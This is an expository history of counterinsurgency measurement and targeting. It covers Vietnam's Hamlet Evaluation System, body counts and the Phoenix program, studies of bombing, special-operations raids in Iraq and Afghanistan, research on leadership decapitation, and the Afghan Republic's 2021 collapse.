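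Nouri al-Maliki, who became Iraq's prime minister in 2006, was in a more difficult position. He relied on American troops to fight the Sunni insurgency, but also on the votes of Shiite parties, some of which had militias that the Americans wanted him to disarm. That October, American soldiers searching for a kidnapped comrade set up checkpoints around Sadr City, a militia stronghold in Baghdad. Maliki ordered them to take the checkpoints down, and they did.

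## Measuring pacification in South Vietnam

In South Vietnam, as later in Iraq, the United States was defending a government that did not control much of its own country. Communist insurgents, known as the Viet Cong, lived among the rural population and had North Vietnam's support. American forces had overwhelming firepower and dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of the South. But the war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so American officials tried to measure progress in other ways.

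Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, had used statistical analysis to run the Ford Motor Company and expected the same of the Pentagon. Staff put field reports on punched cards and fed them into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. In late 1967, officials cited the results as evidence that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived under government control. At the end of January 1968, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns in the Tet Offensive.

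### How a hamlet got its grade

The officials' estimate came from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam started in January 1967. It tracked pacification, the effort to bring a contested population under government control. A hamlet was a cluster of houses, and several hamlets made up a village. Each month, the senior American adviser in every district graded its hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), except those the Viet Cong controlled outright. Provincial advisers reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon.

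Pool, Fowler and colleagues tested the system for the US Army in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). Starting in August 1967, they interviewed 40 district advisers, while Vietnamese students questioned 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. Twenty-two of the advisers could not speak Vietnamese, and most of the 40 relied on their own observations and on the South Vietnamese district chief. Seven of the 11 advisers who considered their districts insecure had visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets, so they knew least about the places where the Viet Cong were probably strongest.

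The advisers' overall grades had almost no relationship to grades based on the villagers' answers. The two were within one letter of each other in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent. The advisers did better on security, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with those based on interviews with hamlet chiefs (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for following security trends, but less so for schools, health care and the economy.

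That conclusion may be too generous. Nearly half the advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as sources, so some of the agreement may have come from advisers repeating what the chiefs had told them. The interviewers also stayed out of the least secure hamlets because of the danger.

In July 1969 the Americans began testing a revised system in which advisers no longer chose the grade. They and their staffs answered 169 questions, some monthly and others quarterly, on subjects such as Viet Cong attacks and tax collection. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) reconstructed how a computer turned the answers into a letter grade.

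The computer started by giving each of the five grades a 20 percent chance. After each answer, it adjusted these chances using a table of how often hamlets of each grade would give that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of A hamlets would report no attacks, compared with 60 percent of B hamlets, 40 percent of C, 15 percent of D and 5 percent of E. These numbers add up to 200, so if a hamlet reported no attacks, its chance of being an A would rise from 20 percent to 80 divided by 200, or 40 percent. The chances for B, C, D and E would become 30, 20, 7.5 and 2.5 percent.

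After repeating this for every question on a subject, the computer gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, and calculated the average score. In the example, the average is 3.975, which rounds to 4, or a B. The computer did this for 19 subjects, then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until it had a single grade. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

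The final letter grade looked more exact than the judgments behind it. The designers had asked military officers to estimate the percentages in the tables, and the officers disagreed widely. The designers threw out the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest.

### When a measure becomes a target

If superiors reward a number, the people reporting it can often raise it without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

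The body count, the American tally of enemy dead, was especially easy to distort. It mattered because American strategy depended on reaching a "crossover point," when the Viet Cong would lose fighters faster than they could replace them. But soldiers often could not tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer, and officers who wanted a high count had a reason to report both as enemy fighters.

The pressure may also have affected whom soldiers shot. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. In a survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19 percent said their forces had followed those rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969. Most of the others said the troops had followed them fairly well.

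Even an honest body count would have been a poor measure of progress if the killing brought the enemy new recruits. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that armies still confuse efficiency with effectiveness, much as Feldstein said leaders did in the war on Iran.

The Phoenix program, which the CIA helped set up in 1967 and 1968, was supposed to be more precise. It targeted the Viet Cong's political organization, the people who recruited fighters, collected taxes and spread propaganda in the villages. South Vietnamese police and special units, with American advisers, tried to "neutralize" them by capturing them, killing them or persuading them to defect. William Colby, who had run the American side of pacification, told Congress in 1971 that more than 20,000 people had been killed.

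Phoenix was meant to use violence selectively, against individuals for what they had done, but it had quotas for neutralizations. A district could fill its quota by arresting farmers who had paid Viet Cong taxes under threat, and they were much easier to find than senior organizers, who were probably in hiding and under armed protection. Officials could also label people killed in ordinary fighting as members of the Viet Cong's political organization. Some residents denounced personal enemies, and some officials arrested innocent people to extort money from their families.

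Nobody knows how many of the victims were innocent. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas note in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that civilians may suffer disproportionately even when a government tries to be selective, because insurgents are harder to find and kill. Like collective punishment, false accusations left people with little to gain by obeying the government, and the Viet Cong might at least protect them. RAND interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968, mostly before Phoenix was fully under way. Those who had volunteered for the Viet Cong were more likely than draftees to have grievances against the government, and false accusations were a common one.

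District advisers faced a milder form of the same pressure. They were grading places they were supposed to be improving, so a low grade could reflect badly on their own work. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders put more emphasis on the reports, advisers might take it as a call to show progress, and recommended that the Army judge advisers on candor and accuracy instead.

The evidence that advisers inflated their ratings is mixed, and much weaker than the case against the body count. David Donovan, an officer who watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that they raised their ratings over time to fake progress. But Pool and colleagues found no upward drift during advisers' tours, and Dell and Querubin report that ratings tended to fall in the early 1970s.

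An honest adviser could still misread a quiet hamlet. The government might control it securely, or the Viet Cong might control it so completely that they did not need violence. More attacks could mean either that the insurgents were gaining ground or that they were fighting to keep what they had. The questionnaire therefore also covered Viet Cong units, taxes and political activity, but these were harder for a visiting American to observe than an attack.

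### Bombing and control in 1969

Despite their faults, the hamlet records allow researchers to test whether bombing helped pacification. American aircraft dropped about four times as great a tonnage of bombs on the South as on the North. Officials hoped the bombing would kill insurgents, deter villages from helping them, and drive peasants into towns where the government could control them. Critics thought it would turn survivors against the government.

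Bombing was indiscriminate violence because it hit people based on where they lived, regardless of what they had done. Half the bombs from the F-105, a common American fighter-bomber, landed more than 447 feet from their targets, so the plane could hit a village but not the particular house where a guerrilla slept.

Kocher and colleagues followed about 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. They measured control on a five-point scale, using the Hamlet Evaluation System's ratings of Viet Cong military activity, and took the locations of air strikes from pilots' post-mission reports. The table compares hamlets with and without an air strike within two kilometers of their center in September.

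| Control in July | Moved toward government by December: not bombed | Moved toward government by December: bombed | Moved toward Viet Cong by December: not bombed | Moved toward Viet Cong by December: bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government | – | – | 31% | 60% |
| Moderate government | 12% | 1% | 25% | 36% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate Viet Cong | 50% | 39% | 3% | 4% |
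| Full Viet Cong | 49% | 26% | – | – |

The government did worse in bombed hamlets than in unbombed ones at every starting level of control. The differences could be due to chance among contested hamlets and among hamlets under full government control, since only ten of the latter were bombed.

The pattern could also have arisen because American aircraft bombed hamlets where the Viet Cong were already getting stronger, and which might have moved toward the insurgents anyway. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for Viet Cong strength in the surrounding district. They also matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar terrain, population, wealth and earlier levels of control. After these adjustments, they still found that Viet Cong gains followed bombing.

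Dell and Querubin also used control in July and August to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, then checked whether the predicted bombing was followed by changes in control by December. This test works only if, among hamlets with the same September rating, earlier control had no connection with later changes in control except through the bombing. They doubt this. A five-point rating probably misses some of what made a hamlet easy for the Viet Cong to hold, and those advantages could have lasted from July to December.

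Over the same six months, the number of hamlets under moderate or full Viet Cong control fell from 2,946 to 2,423, so the government was gaining ground while the bombing continued. Kocher and colleagues think occupying hamlets directly was working and that bombing slowed the government's progress.

The political scientist Jason Lyall found the opposite effect in Chechnya, concluding in 2009 that Russia's nearly random shelling of villages reduced insurgent attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen insurgents were organized locally, so their neighbors could more easily pressure them to stop. They also point out that Lyall counted attacks rather than measuring control, and attacks can fall because insurgents have taken over.

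### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

Dell and Querubin found a better comparison in the scoring system. From 1970, planners used a hamlet's grade as one factor in deciding where to send aircraft, but they saw only the final letter. Rounding could give two almost identical hamlets different grades.

Suppose the system had only two subjects. Hamlet X scores 4.7 and 4.49, which the computer rounds to 5 and 4. Their average is 4.5, which it rounds down to 4, so Hamlet X gets a B. Hamlet Y scores 4.7 and 4.5, both of which the computer rounds to 5, so Hamlet Y gets an A. The hamlets differ by only a hundredth of a point on one subject, but near the line between A and B, a hamlet with a B had about a 10 percent chance of being hit in a given month, and one with an A about a 5 percent chance. Near the line between D and E, the chances were about 55 percent for a D and 75 percent for an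 E.

Luck largely determined whether a hamlet fell just above or just below a cutoff between grades, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the bombing. Advisers could hardly have pushed a hamlet across a cutoff, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores. The two groups also looked alike before they received their grades. In the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them, hamlets just below a cutoff were not bombed more often afterward. Planners also did not send more ground troops to hamlets just below a cutoff in the quarter after a grade came out.

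Before the United States withdrew, the share of months with air or artillery strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line than for those just above it. The published estimates imply that the hamlets just below were about 4.5 points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad in their village. Dividing 4.5 by 4.4 shows that each extra point of bombing raised the chance of a squad by slightly more than one point. The average hamlet was hit in 26 percent of months, so at that rate average bombing raised the chance by about 27 points compared with no bombing.

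| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collected taxes regularly | 70% | −25 points |
| Village committee had all its members | 84% | −21 points |
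| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in noncommunist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. For guerrilla squads, the margin of error runs from about 5 to 49 points. The squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village, so the increase did not come only from the Viet Cong moving units around. Bombing also damaged the ordinary work of government on which lasting control depends, such as collecting taxes and running schools.

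The grades made the problem worse. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely.

Most of the outcomes came from the same questionnaires as the grades, and advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing. Dell and Querubin therefore checked military records and public opinion surveys, which showed effects in the same direction. The effects were also similar in data the South Vietnamese collected in the year after the Americans left.

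The design measures how bombing affected hamlets that were bombed because of their grade. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have bombed it regardless of the hamlet's grade, so the results show little about such strikes. They are most relevant when an air force can strike more targets than it has good intelligence about.

### Army and Marine methods

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting the insurgency. The US Marines commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam until March 1970, while the US Army commanded the region just south of it. The Marines put small units in villages alongside local militias, built schools and clinics, and limited their use of heavy weapons. The Army relied on large search-and-destroy raids and heavy firepower. The historian Austin Long found that after the Army took over several districts from the Marines in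 1967, 88 percent of the artillery rounds it fired there had no specific target.

Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary, those on the Marine side had better schools and health care. The Viet Cong attacked them less and were less likely to have armed fighters there. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 percentage points more likely to call the American presence beneficial.

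Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common on both sides before the Marines arrived, and soldiers in the two services had similar aptitude scores. But the Marine side had more roads, and the comparison cannot show which of the Marines' methods mattered or whether their approach was better than staying out of the war.

The Marines also had no measurable effect on the Viet Cong's political organization, which was active in about 87 percent of the hamlets near the boundary. A commander who counted only attacks could have concluded that the Viet Cong had largely left the Marine side, even though their organizers were still working there.

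### Did the metrics lose the war?

The Hamlet Evaluation System was more useful than its reputation suggests. Dell and Querubin found that large changes in a hamlet's score followed real changes in security. Kocher and colleagues point out that if advisers everywhere were somewhat too optimistic, the total number of secure hamlets would be too high, but comparisons between hamlets could still be informative. The military's own computer records contained most of the evidence that bombing was backfiring.

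In 1967, Pool and colleagues found that headquarters in most regions barely used the system to manage pacification. Typically, a major or captain read the reports and used material from them in briefings. The historian Gregory Daddis argues that the main failing was relying too much on summary statistics without thinking enough about what they implied for policy.

Numbers alone did not keep the United States in the war. McNamara, the official most associated with them, was urging President Johnson to plan a way out as early as 1966, as unfavorable evidence mounted. Johnson's national security advisers, McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow, had argued for force largely from theories about deterrence and economic development.

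The hamlet grades were also not designed to predict a conventional invasion, which is how the North defeated South Vietnam in 1975, two years after American troops had left. Historians such as Lewis Sorley argue that pacification after the Tet Offensive worked better than most observers believed. The gains in late 1969 support this view, although hundreds of thousands of American troops were still in the country at the time.

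The body count and the Phoenix quotas gave officials reasons to harm innocent people, and the hamlet grades led to bombing in places where it helped the Viet Cong. These were serious failures, but the claim that metrics lost the war is too strong, because accurate numbers would not have stopped the North Vietnamese army.

However, the United States wanted pacification to help build a South Vietnamese state that could survive without American forces. A hamlet could deserve an A while American troops and money supported the government, and still no one would know how it would fare without them. Bombing had also weakened the local governments that would have to manage alone, though we cannot tell from the hamlet studies how much this mattered in 1975.

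## Targeting networks and the killing of leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Phoenix program aimed to remove the Viet Cong's organizers one by one, but South Vietnamese officials often didn't know who the organizers were. American special operations forces had a similar problem in Iraq after 2003, but they had drones, phone intercepts and captured computers. Within three years they were carrying out about ten raids a night.

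The Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency* describes al-Qaeda in Iraq as the most disruptive of the country's several insurgent groups. Its leader, the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, recruited Sunnis who had lost jobs and status after the invasion and feared rule by the Shiite majority.

### Why removing the top leaders was not enough

The Joint Special Operations Command runs some of the US military's most secretive units, which had trained for rare missions such as hostage rescues. Its task force in Iraq at first hunted the former Iraqi officials pictured on the Pentagon's deck of playing cards (Shultz 2018, *The Irreducible Minimum*). It captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, but by April 2004 insurgent incidents had risen from about 200 a week to more than 600.

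General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the task force, discussed its mistakes in the Brookings Institution's *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013). Under its early plan against al-Qaeda, called "2+7," the task force expected the organization to collapse if it lost its top two leaders and the next seven. McChrystal came to think that few organizations work this way. Baghdad had 14 car bombs on some days, and each one required people to choose the target, find the parts and build the bomb, and usually someone to film the explosion for propaganda. McChrystal's staff studied the Allied bombing of Germany, looking for a single component whose loss would stop everything, and concluded that there wasn't one.

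The task force therefore concentrated on the middle ranks, the people who ran bomb workshops, moved money and commanded local cells. They were easier to find than Zarqawi because they had to travel and communicate to do their jobs.

### How one raid led to the next

In *Employing ISR*, Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008) describe the task force's method as a cycle of five steps: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyze. Michael Flynn had been McChrystal's intelligence chief.

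Finding meant getting a first lead on someone, perhaps from a prisoner or an intercepted call. Fixing meant establishing where that person was at that moment. The finish was the raid or air strike. The raiders then exploited what they had captured by questioning prisoners and copying phones, computers and papers. What analysts learned from this material about other members of the network gave the task force its next lead.

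No single source of intelligence was enough to identify and track a target. Intercepted signals could locate a phone but might not reveal who was carrying it. A drone's camera could follow a man without identifying him, and its view was too narrow to search a city. An informant might know what a man was planning but not where he would sleep that night. But if an informant named a courier and intercepted signals located his phone in a particular district, a drone could find his car there and follow it to the people he met.

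Analysts recorded every house and vehicle a suspect visited, and some watched a man for so long that they could recognize his walk. Commanders sometimes let a suspect keep moving, at the risk of losing him, because finding his contacts was worth more than arresting him. They usually preferred capturing people to killing them, because prisoners could give them information.

At first the last two steps were the slowest. When McChrystal took over, raiding teams bagged captured phones and papers and sent them to headquarters in Baghdad, where some lay unread for weeks. Different agencies handled different steps, and each lost time and information when it passed the work on. The task force brought CIA officers, eavesdropping specialists and interrogators together with the people planning raids. Getting from one target to the next had once taken up to two weeks, but by 2006 a team could raid a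 house, read what it found there and raid two more places the same night.

Drones also reduced the number of soldiers each raid needed. A typical raid had taken about 120 people, of whom 100 guarded and supported the 20 who entered the building. With drone video of the surroundings, the 20 could go alone, so the same 120 people could raid six targets instead of one.

According to McChrystal, the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. Shultz writes that the task force kept up the 2006 pace into 2009, although one of the commanders he interviewed put the rate in 2009 at only two or three raids a night.

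Giving the whole army this capability would have been hard. Flynn and colleagues recommend keeping three aircraft over a set of targets around the clock, and accept that some units would have to go without.

### Zarqawi and the commanders below him

American aircraft killed Zarqawi in June 2006. Interrogators had talked to a prisoner for weeks before he helped them find Zarqawi's spiritual adviser. The task force also conducted more than 600 hours of surveillance on the network around him.

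Zarqawi's death did not reduce the violence. Incidents passed 1,400 a week in September and reached nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007. McChrystal thinks Zarqawi had arguably already achieved his main aim of starting the civil war that followed the Samarra shrine bombing.

The losses among commanders below Zarqawi may have mattered more than his death, depending on how quickly the network could replace them. In a hypothetical network with 100 mid-level posts, if raids empty 10 posts a month and each takes three months to fill, about 30 will be vacant at any time and the average commander will last seven months. If the pace of raids doubles, about 60 posts will be vacant and the average commander will last two months, which is hardly long enough to learn the job. But if the network can fill a post in two weeks, the original pace will leave only about 5 posts vacant. If the raids stop, a network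 that takes three months to fill a post will be back to full strength in three months.

Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and successor, told Shultz that the task force could see a bomb-making cell's output fall after raids, watch the cell recover and then hit it again. Prisoners and intercepted messages also described a weakening organization. This account is plausible, but it comes mostly from the people who ran the raids, and McChrystal acknowledged that the task force never knew how many commanders there were.

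LobeLog's *Management by McChrystal*, however, cites internal military data showing that attacks on American forces increased after the killing of insurgent leaders in Iraq, because their successors were more aggressive. This account is secondhand, and it does not necessarily contradict McRaven, because a new commander may attack more often to prove himself while the network as a whole is losing skilled people.

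### Why violence fell in 2007 and 2008

By the end of 2009 there were fewer than 200 incidents a week, and American deaths had fallen from 904 in 2007 to 149 in 2009. The raids overlapped with the American reinforcement of 2007 (the "surge") and the Sunni tribes' change of sides (the "Awakening").

The journalist Bob Woodward called secret targeting operations "very possibly" the biggest factor in the fall in violence in Iraq, according to The Nation's *The Secret Behind the Surge*. The timing doesn't fit this view well, because the task force was already carrying out 300 raids a month in August 2006 and violence kept rising for almost another year. Attrition can take time to work, and the Los Angeles Times' *Book says U.S. spied on Maliki, other top Iraqis* reports that the techniques Woodward described were new in 2007. Still, something besides the number of raids must have changed.

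*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) argues that violence fell so quickly because the surge and the Awakening reinforced each other. Former insurgents in the Sons of Iraq, the local Sunni guard units, could identify al-Qaeda's members, safe houses and roadside bombs. Earlier groups of Sunnis had tried to change sides, but American forces gave them too little protection and al-Qaeda killed many of them. The surge put more troops close enough to protect the new units.

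To test this, Biddle and colleagues used military records and interviews with 70 officers. In 38 areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had formed, they compared violence in the three months before with violence in the three months after. The trend improved in 24 of them. On average, violence had been falling each month by 2.5 percent of the area's worst monthly total, and afterward it fell by 5.8 percent. At the slower rate, they estimate, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left in July 2008.

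In a 2013 exchange of letters, *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues point out that the sample left out places where no Sons of Iraq unit formed, and that in eight of the 24 areas that supported the thesis, violence was already falling before a unit formed. They give more credit for the decline to Muqtada al-Sadr, the leader of a powerful Shiite militia, who declared a cease-fire at the end of August 2007. Civilian deaths dropped from 2,390 that month to 1,287 in September.

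That drop probably overstates the effect of the cease-fire, because the August total included truck bombs that killed hundreds of members of the Yazidi minority in northern Iraq, far from Sadr's militia. The cease-fire may also have resulted partly from the other changes. Biddle and colleagues argue that once Sunni insurgents stopped fighting, Shiites had less need for a militia to protect them, and American troops were free to confront it.

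Lindsay and Long, who had both worked in Anbar province, objected that the Awakening began there before the surge and did not depend on it. Near the Syrian border in 2005, a tribe had driven out al-Qaeda with the support of a single Marine battalion. Lindsay and Long also complained that Biddle and colleagues had dismissed special operations too casually. Biddle and colleagues' article mentions leadership targeting only in a footnote and does not test its effect.

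Minkov and Tikuisis find in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* that violence had generally peaked before the surge, but the national totals that Shultz cites kept rising until the summer of 2007.

The raids probably became more effective when Sunnis changed sides, because former insurgents could supply names that drone surveillance could not. General David Petraeus, who took command in Iraq in February 2007, increased raids against the leaders he thought would never make peace and, as part of the same plan, made deals with as many of their followers as possible. In the Belfer Center's *David Petraeus on Strategic Command*, he says the United States could not "kill or capture" its way out of an "industrial strength insurgency." His forces opened 77 more outposts in and around Baghdad, and residents usually began sharing information within a week or two of the soldiers moving in. None of these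 studies can show how much of the improvement came from the raids alone.

### How al-Qaeda in Iraq came back

By 2009 the group had shrunk to what General Raymond Odierno, then the American commander in Iraq, called the "irreducible minimum," though it could still carry out occasional attacks. In 2010 it lost 26 leaders, including the top two, and chose Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as its new head. A former Saddam-era officer known as Haji Bakr took charge of operations.

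Recruiting was also becoming easier for the group. Prime Minister Maliki's government had planned to give the Sons of Iraq jobs in the security forces, but fewer than 10,000 of the more than 90,000 members got them. Iraqi officials said in 2010 that hundreds had joined the insurgents. One former leader of the Awakening said its members could stay with the government and risk being killed, or help al-Qaeda as double agents. Maliki also replaced Sunni officers with loyalists and used Iraq's own counterterrorism troops against his political rivals.

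The American task force left in 2011, after Washington and Baghdad failed to agree on terms for keeping troops in Iraq. The civil war in Syria then gave the group a refuge across the border. In June 2014, now calling itself Islamic State, it captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. Shultz writes that the group routed 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police in six days.

Some Americans blame President Obama for withdrawing troops, while others blame Maliki for wasting the opportunity the fall in violence gave him. Shultz finds some truth in both views. More raids could have kept the group short of commanders for longer, but they could not have made Sunnis trust Maliki's government. McChrystal himself had said the group would remain able to reemerge until Iraqis dealt with the political causes of the conflict.

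### Raids on the Taliban

McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in 2009, and Petraeus succeeded him a year later. NATO reported that in 90 days in the summer of 2010, special operations forces killed or captured 365 insurgent leaders. *The Cost of Kill/Capture* (2011), a report by the Open Society Foundations, put night raids that winter at about 19 a night, nearly twice the highest rate in Iraq, and found that the raids caused widespread anger among Afghans.

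The Taliban kept replacing the leaders they lost. In a July 2009 review that WikiLeaks later published, the CIA had judged them good at this, especially in the middle ranks. NATO officers said the new commanders were younger and less experienced, which suggests that the losses did hurt the movement. But Farrell and Giustozzi, in *The Taliban at War* (2013), describe how it adapted in Helmand province by centralizing its command and training its fighters better.

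The Taliban's most senior leaders lived in Pakistan, where the raiding teams could rarely go. An American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, there in May 2016. The group named a successor within days, faster than Iran's rulers replaced Khamenei in 2026.

Afghanistan also had no equivalent of the Sons of Iraq. Petraeus knew that the Afghan forces would never be large enough to secure many rural areas, so he backed a village police program. Biddle and colleagues warned that these recruits were not organized groups of insurgents who had changed sides. Recruiting them therefore did not weaken the Taliban, and they usually knew less about its members and hiding places than defectors would have.

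### What the studies of decapitation found

Political scientists who have studied larger numbers of groups disagree about whether decapitation helps governments. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) and Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that it does. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that it often does not, especially against older and larger groups.

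| Study | Sample | What it compared or measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, 1975–2003 | Successful attempts compared with failed ones | After successful attempts, governments won more often and violence was more likely to fall |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Whether and when each group ended | Groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, especially if they were young |
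| Jordan | 298 cases of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | Whether the group was inactive for the next two years | Older and larger groups tended to survive |

Jordan, Johnston and Price disagree about the effects of killing leaders partly because they define success differently. If a group loses half its strength but keeps fighting, Jordan counts the killing as a failure, while Johnston might record a fall in attacks. Price counts a group's end as a success even if it comes many years after the leader's death, when other causes may have contributed.

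Governments may try hardest to kill the leaders of the most dangerous groups, which would tend to last longer anyway, so decapitation can look less useful than it is. Johnston reduces this problem by comparing successful attempts to kill leaders with failed ones, since luck often decides whether a bomb kills its target. But a well-organized group may be better at protecting its leader, so some attempts may fail because the group is strong.

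Price and Jordan largely agree on the role of a group's age. Price found that a group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not. The effect fell by half within about ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty. Many of the groups that drew the most American attention, including the Taliban, were already old enough for the effect to be weak.

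Jordan's 2014 article, *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, explains how some groups survive the loss of a leader. A bureaucratic group has rules, records and a clear division of work, so a deputy can take over a dead commander's job. A popular group can more easily find recruits, money and places to hide. Either advantage shortens the time a post stays empty. Raids can still stop a planned attack or rescue a hostage.

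Al-Qaeda in Iraq was bureaucratic throughout, with separate branches for finance, propaganda and bomb making, but its support among Sunnis changed. In late 2006 the task force was already raiding at full pace, but in much of the country nobody protected Sunnis who opposed al-Qaeda, and the group could keep replacing its losses. In 2007 and 2008 the Sons of Iraq and American troops held many of the places its fighters had left, and residents could report newcomers with less fear. After 2011 there were no more raids, and the government had alienated many of the Sunnis who had kept al-Qaeda out.

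## The collapse of the Afghan Republic in 2021

Islamic State captured Mosul three years after American troops left Iraq. In Afghanistan, the Taliban captured Kabul before the last American troops had gone.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US agency, spent 17 years investigating what American money had achieved in Afghanistan. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) puts American spending on reconstruction up to mid-2021 at about $144.7 billion, including nearly $90 billion for the Afghan army and police. The United States spent another $763 billion on fighting the war. On July 8, 2021, President Biden said the country had trained and equipped nearly 300,000 serving Afghan soldiers and police. Less than six weeks later, almost all of them had stopped fighting.

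### From Doha to Kabul

On February 29, 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops and contractors by May 1, 2021. The Taliban promised not to attack the United States or its allies, or let others do so from Afghanistan, and to start peace talks with the Afghan government, which had no part in the Doha negotiations. Under American pressure, the Afghan government released 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 of its own people. Most of the released men reportedly went back to the war, and one led the assault on Helmand's capital in July 2021, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

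American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement with the Taliban. General Sami Sadat, who commanded Afghan troops in Helmand, told SIGAR that American aircraft would fire only at fighters who were shooting from within 150 meters of a checkpoint. The rest could wait nearby until the aircraft left to refuel. Another Afghan official put the distance at 500 meters, and the Pentagon did not answer SIGAR's questions about the rules. Under either limit, the Taliban could now gather in large groups, cut roads and move up to the edges of cities.

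On April 14, 2021, Biden announced that the remaining Americans would leave by September 11.

| Date in 2021 | Taliban advance |
|---|---|
| May | Six army bases fall in Baghlan, in the north; 26 outposts and bases in four other provinces surrender after talks |
| June 22 | A major border crossing with Tajikistan falls without a shot |
| Early July | The Taliban seize more than a dozen northern districts as American forces leave Bagram Air Base |
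| Late July | The government has lost roughly half the country's districts |
| August 6 | Zaranj, in the southwest, is the first provincial capital to fall |
| August 7–8 | Four northern capitals fall, including Kunduz |
| August 12–13 | Ghazni, Herat and Kandahar fall |
| August 14 | Mazar-i-Sharif, the largest northern city, falls |
| August 15 | President Ashraf Ghani flees and the Taliban enter Kabul |
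| September 6 | Panjshir is the last province to fall |

The Taliban took 33 of the 34 provinces in ten days. The north had resisted them most strongly in the 1990s, so its early loss was a shock. The army chief, Haibatullah Alizai, told SIGAR that the government had expected Helmand to fall first and had sent its reinforcements south. By August 15, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, in Helmand, fought for two more days until it received an order to stop.

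### An army that needed foreign mechanics

The government had scattered its forces across thousands of small checkpoints, partly to show that it was present in the countryside. American officers had urged it for years to pull these troops back to places it could defend. Ghani's government feared that giving up checkpoints would look weak or like abandoning particular ethnic groups. Once the Taliban had cut the roads, troops at many checkpoints could get ammunition and evacuate their wounded only by air.

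Afghan mechanics knew the air force's Soviet-made Mi-17 helicopters well, and American advisers had expected them to do all the maintenance by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing the Mi-17s with American Black Hawks, partly because of Russia's annexation of Crimea and a shortage of Russian parts. Because of the change, the air force was not expected to manage alone until 2030 at the earliest. In 2020 foreign contractors still did all the maintenance on the Black Hawks.

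About three-quarters of the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left between April and June 2021. Alizai said that before then they could repair a damaged Black Hawk within 24 hours, but afterward it had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. Sadat said 60 percent of the Black Hawks were soon out of use.

Contractors also ran the computer system that listed the army's supplies. Units in the field kept paper records that were not linked to that system, so the ministries often did not know what supplies they had or where they were. Meanwhile, outposts ran out of food and bullets. In one district of Ghazni province, a resident said, the soldiers had been surrounded for a week and were drinking rainwater. When the Taliban attacked, the soldiers held out for an hour and a half.

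### Ghost soldiers

Many of the 300,000 soldiers and police existed only on the payroll. Commanders and officials made up names, or kept those of men who had deserted or died, and collected the pay of these "ghost soldiers." In 2016 the official strength was 319,595, but an Afghan official put the real figure at about 120,000, according to the Star Tribune. Helmand's police chief said that when he asked for help, up to half of the province's 26,000 personnel did not exist. SIGAR's *DOD Efforts to Eliminate Ghost Personnel from ANDSF Systems* quotes him as saying that their salaries had gone to "personal accounts." Khalid Payenda, the Republic's last finance minister, estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 troops were actually available in 2021.

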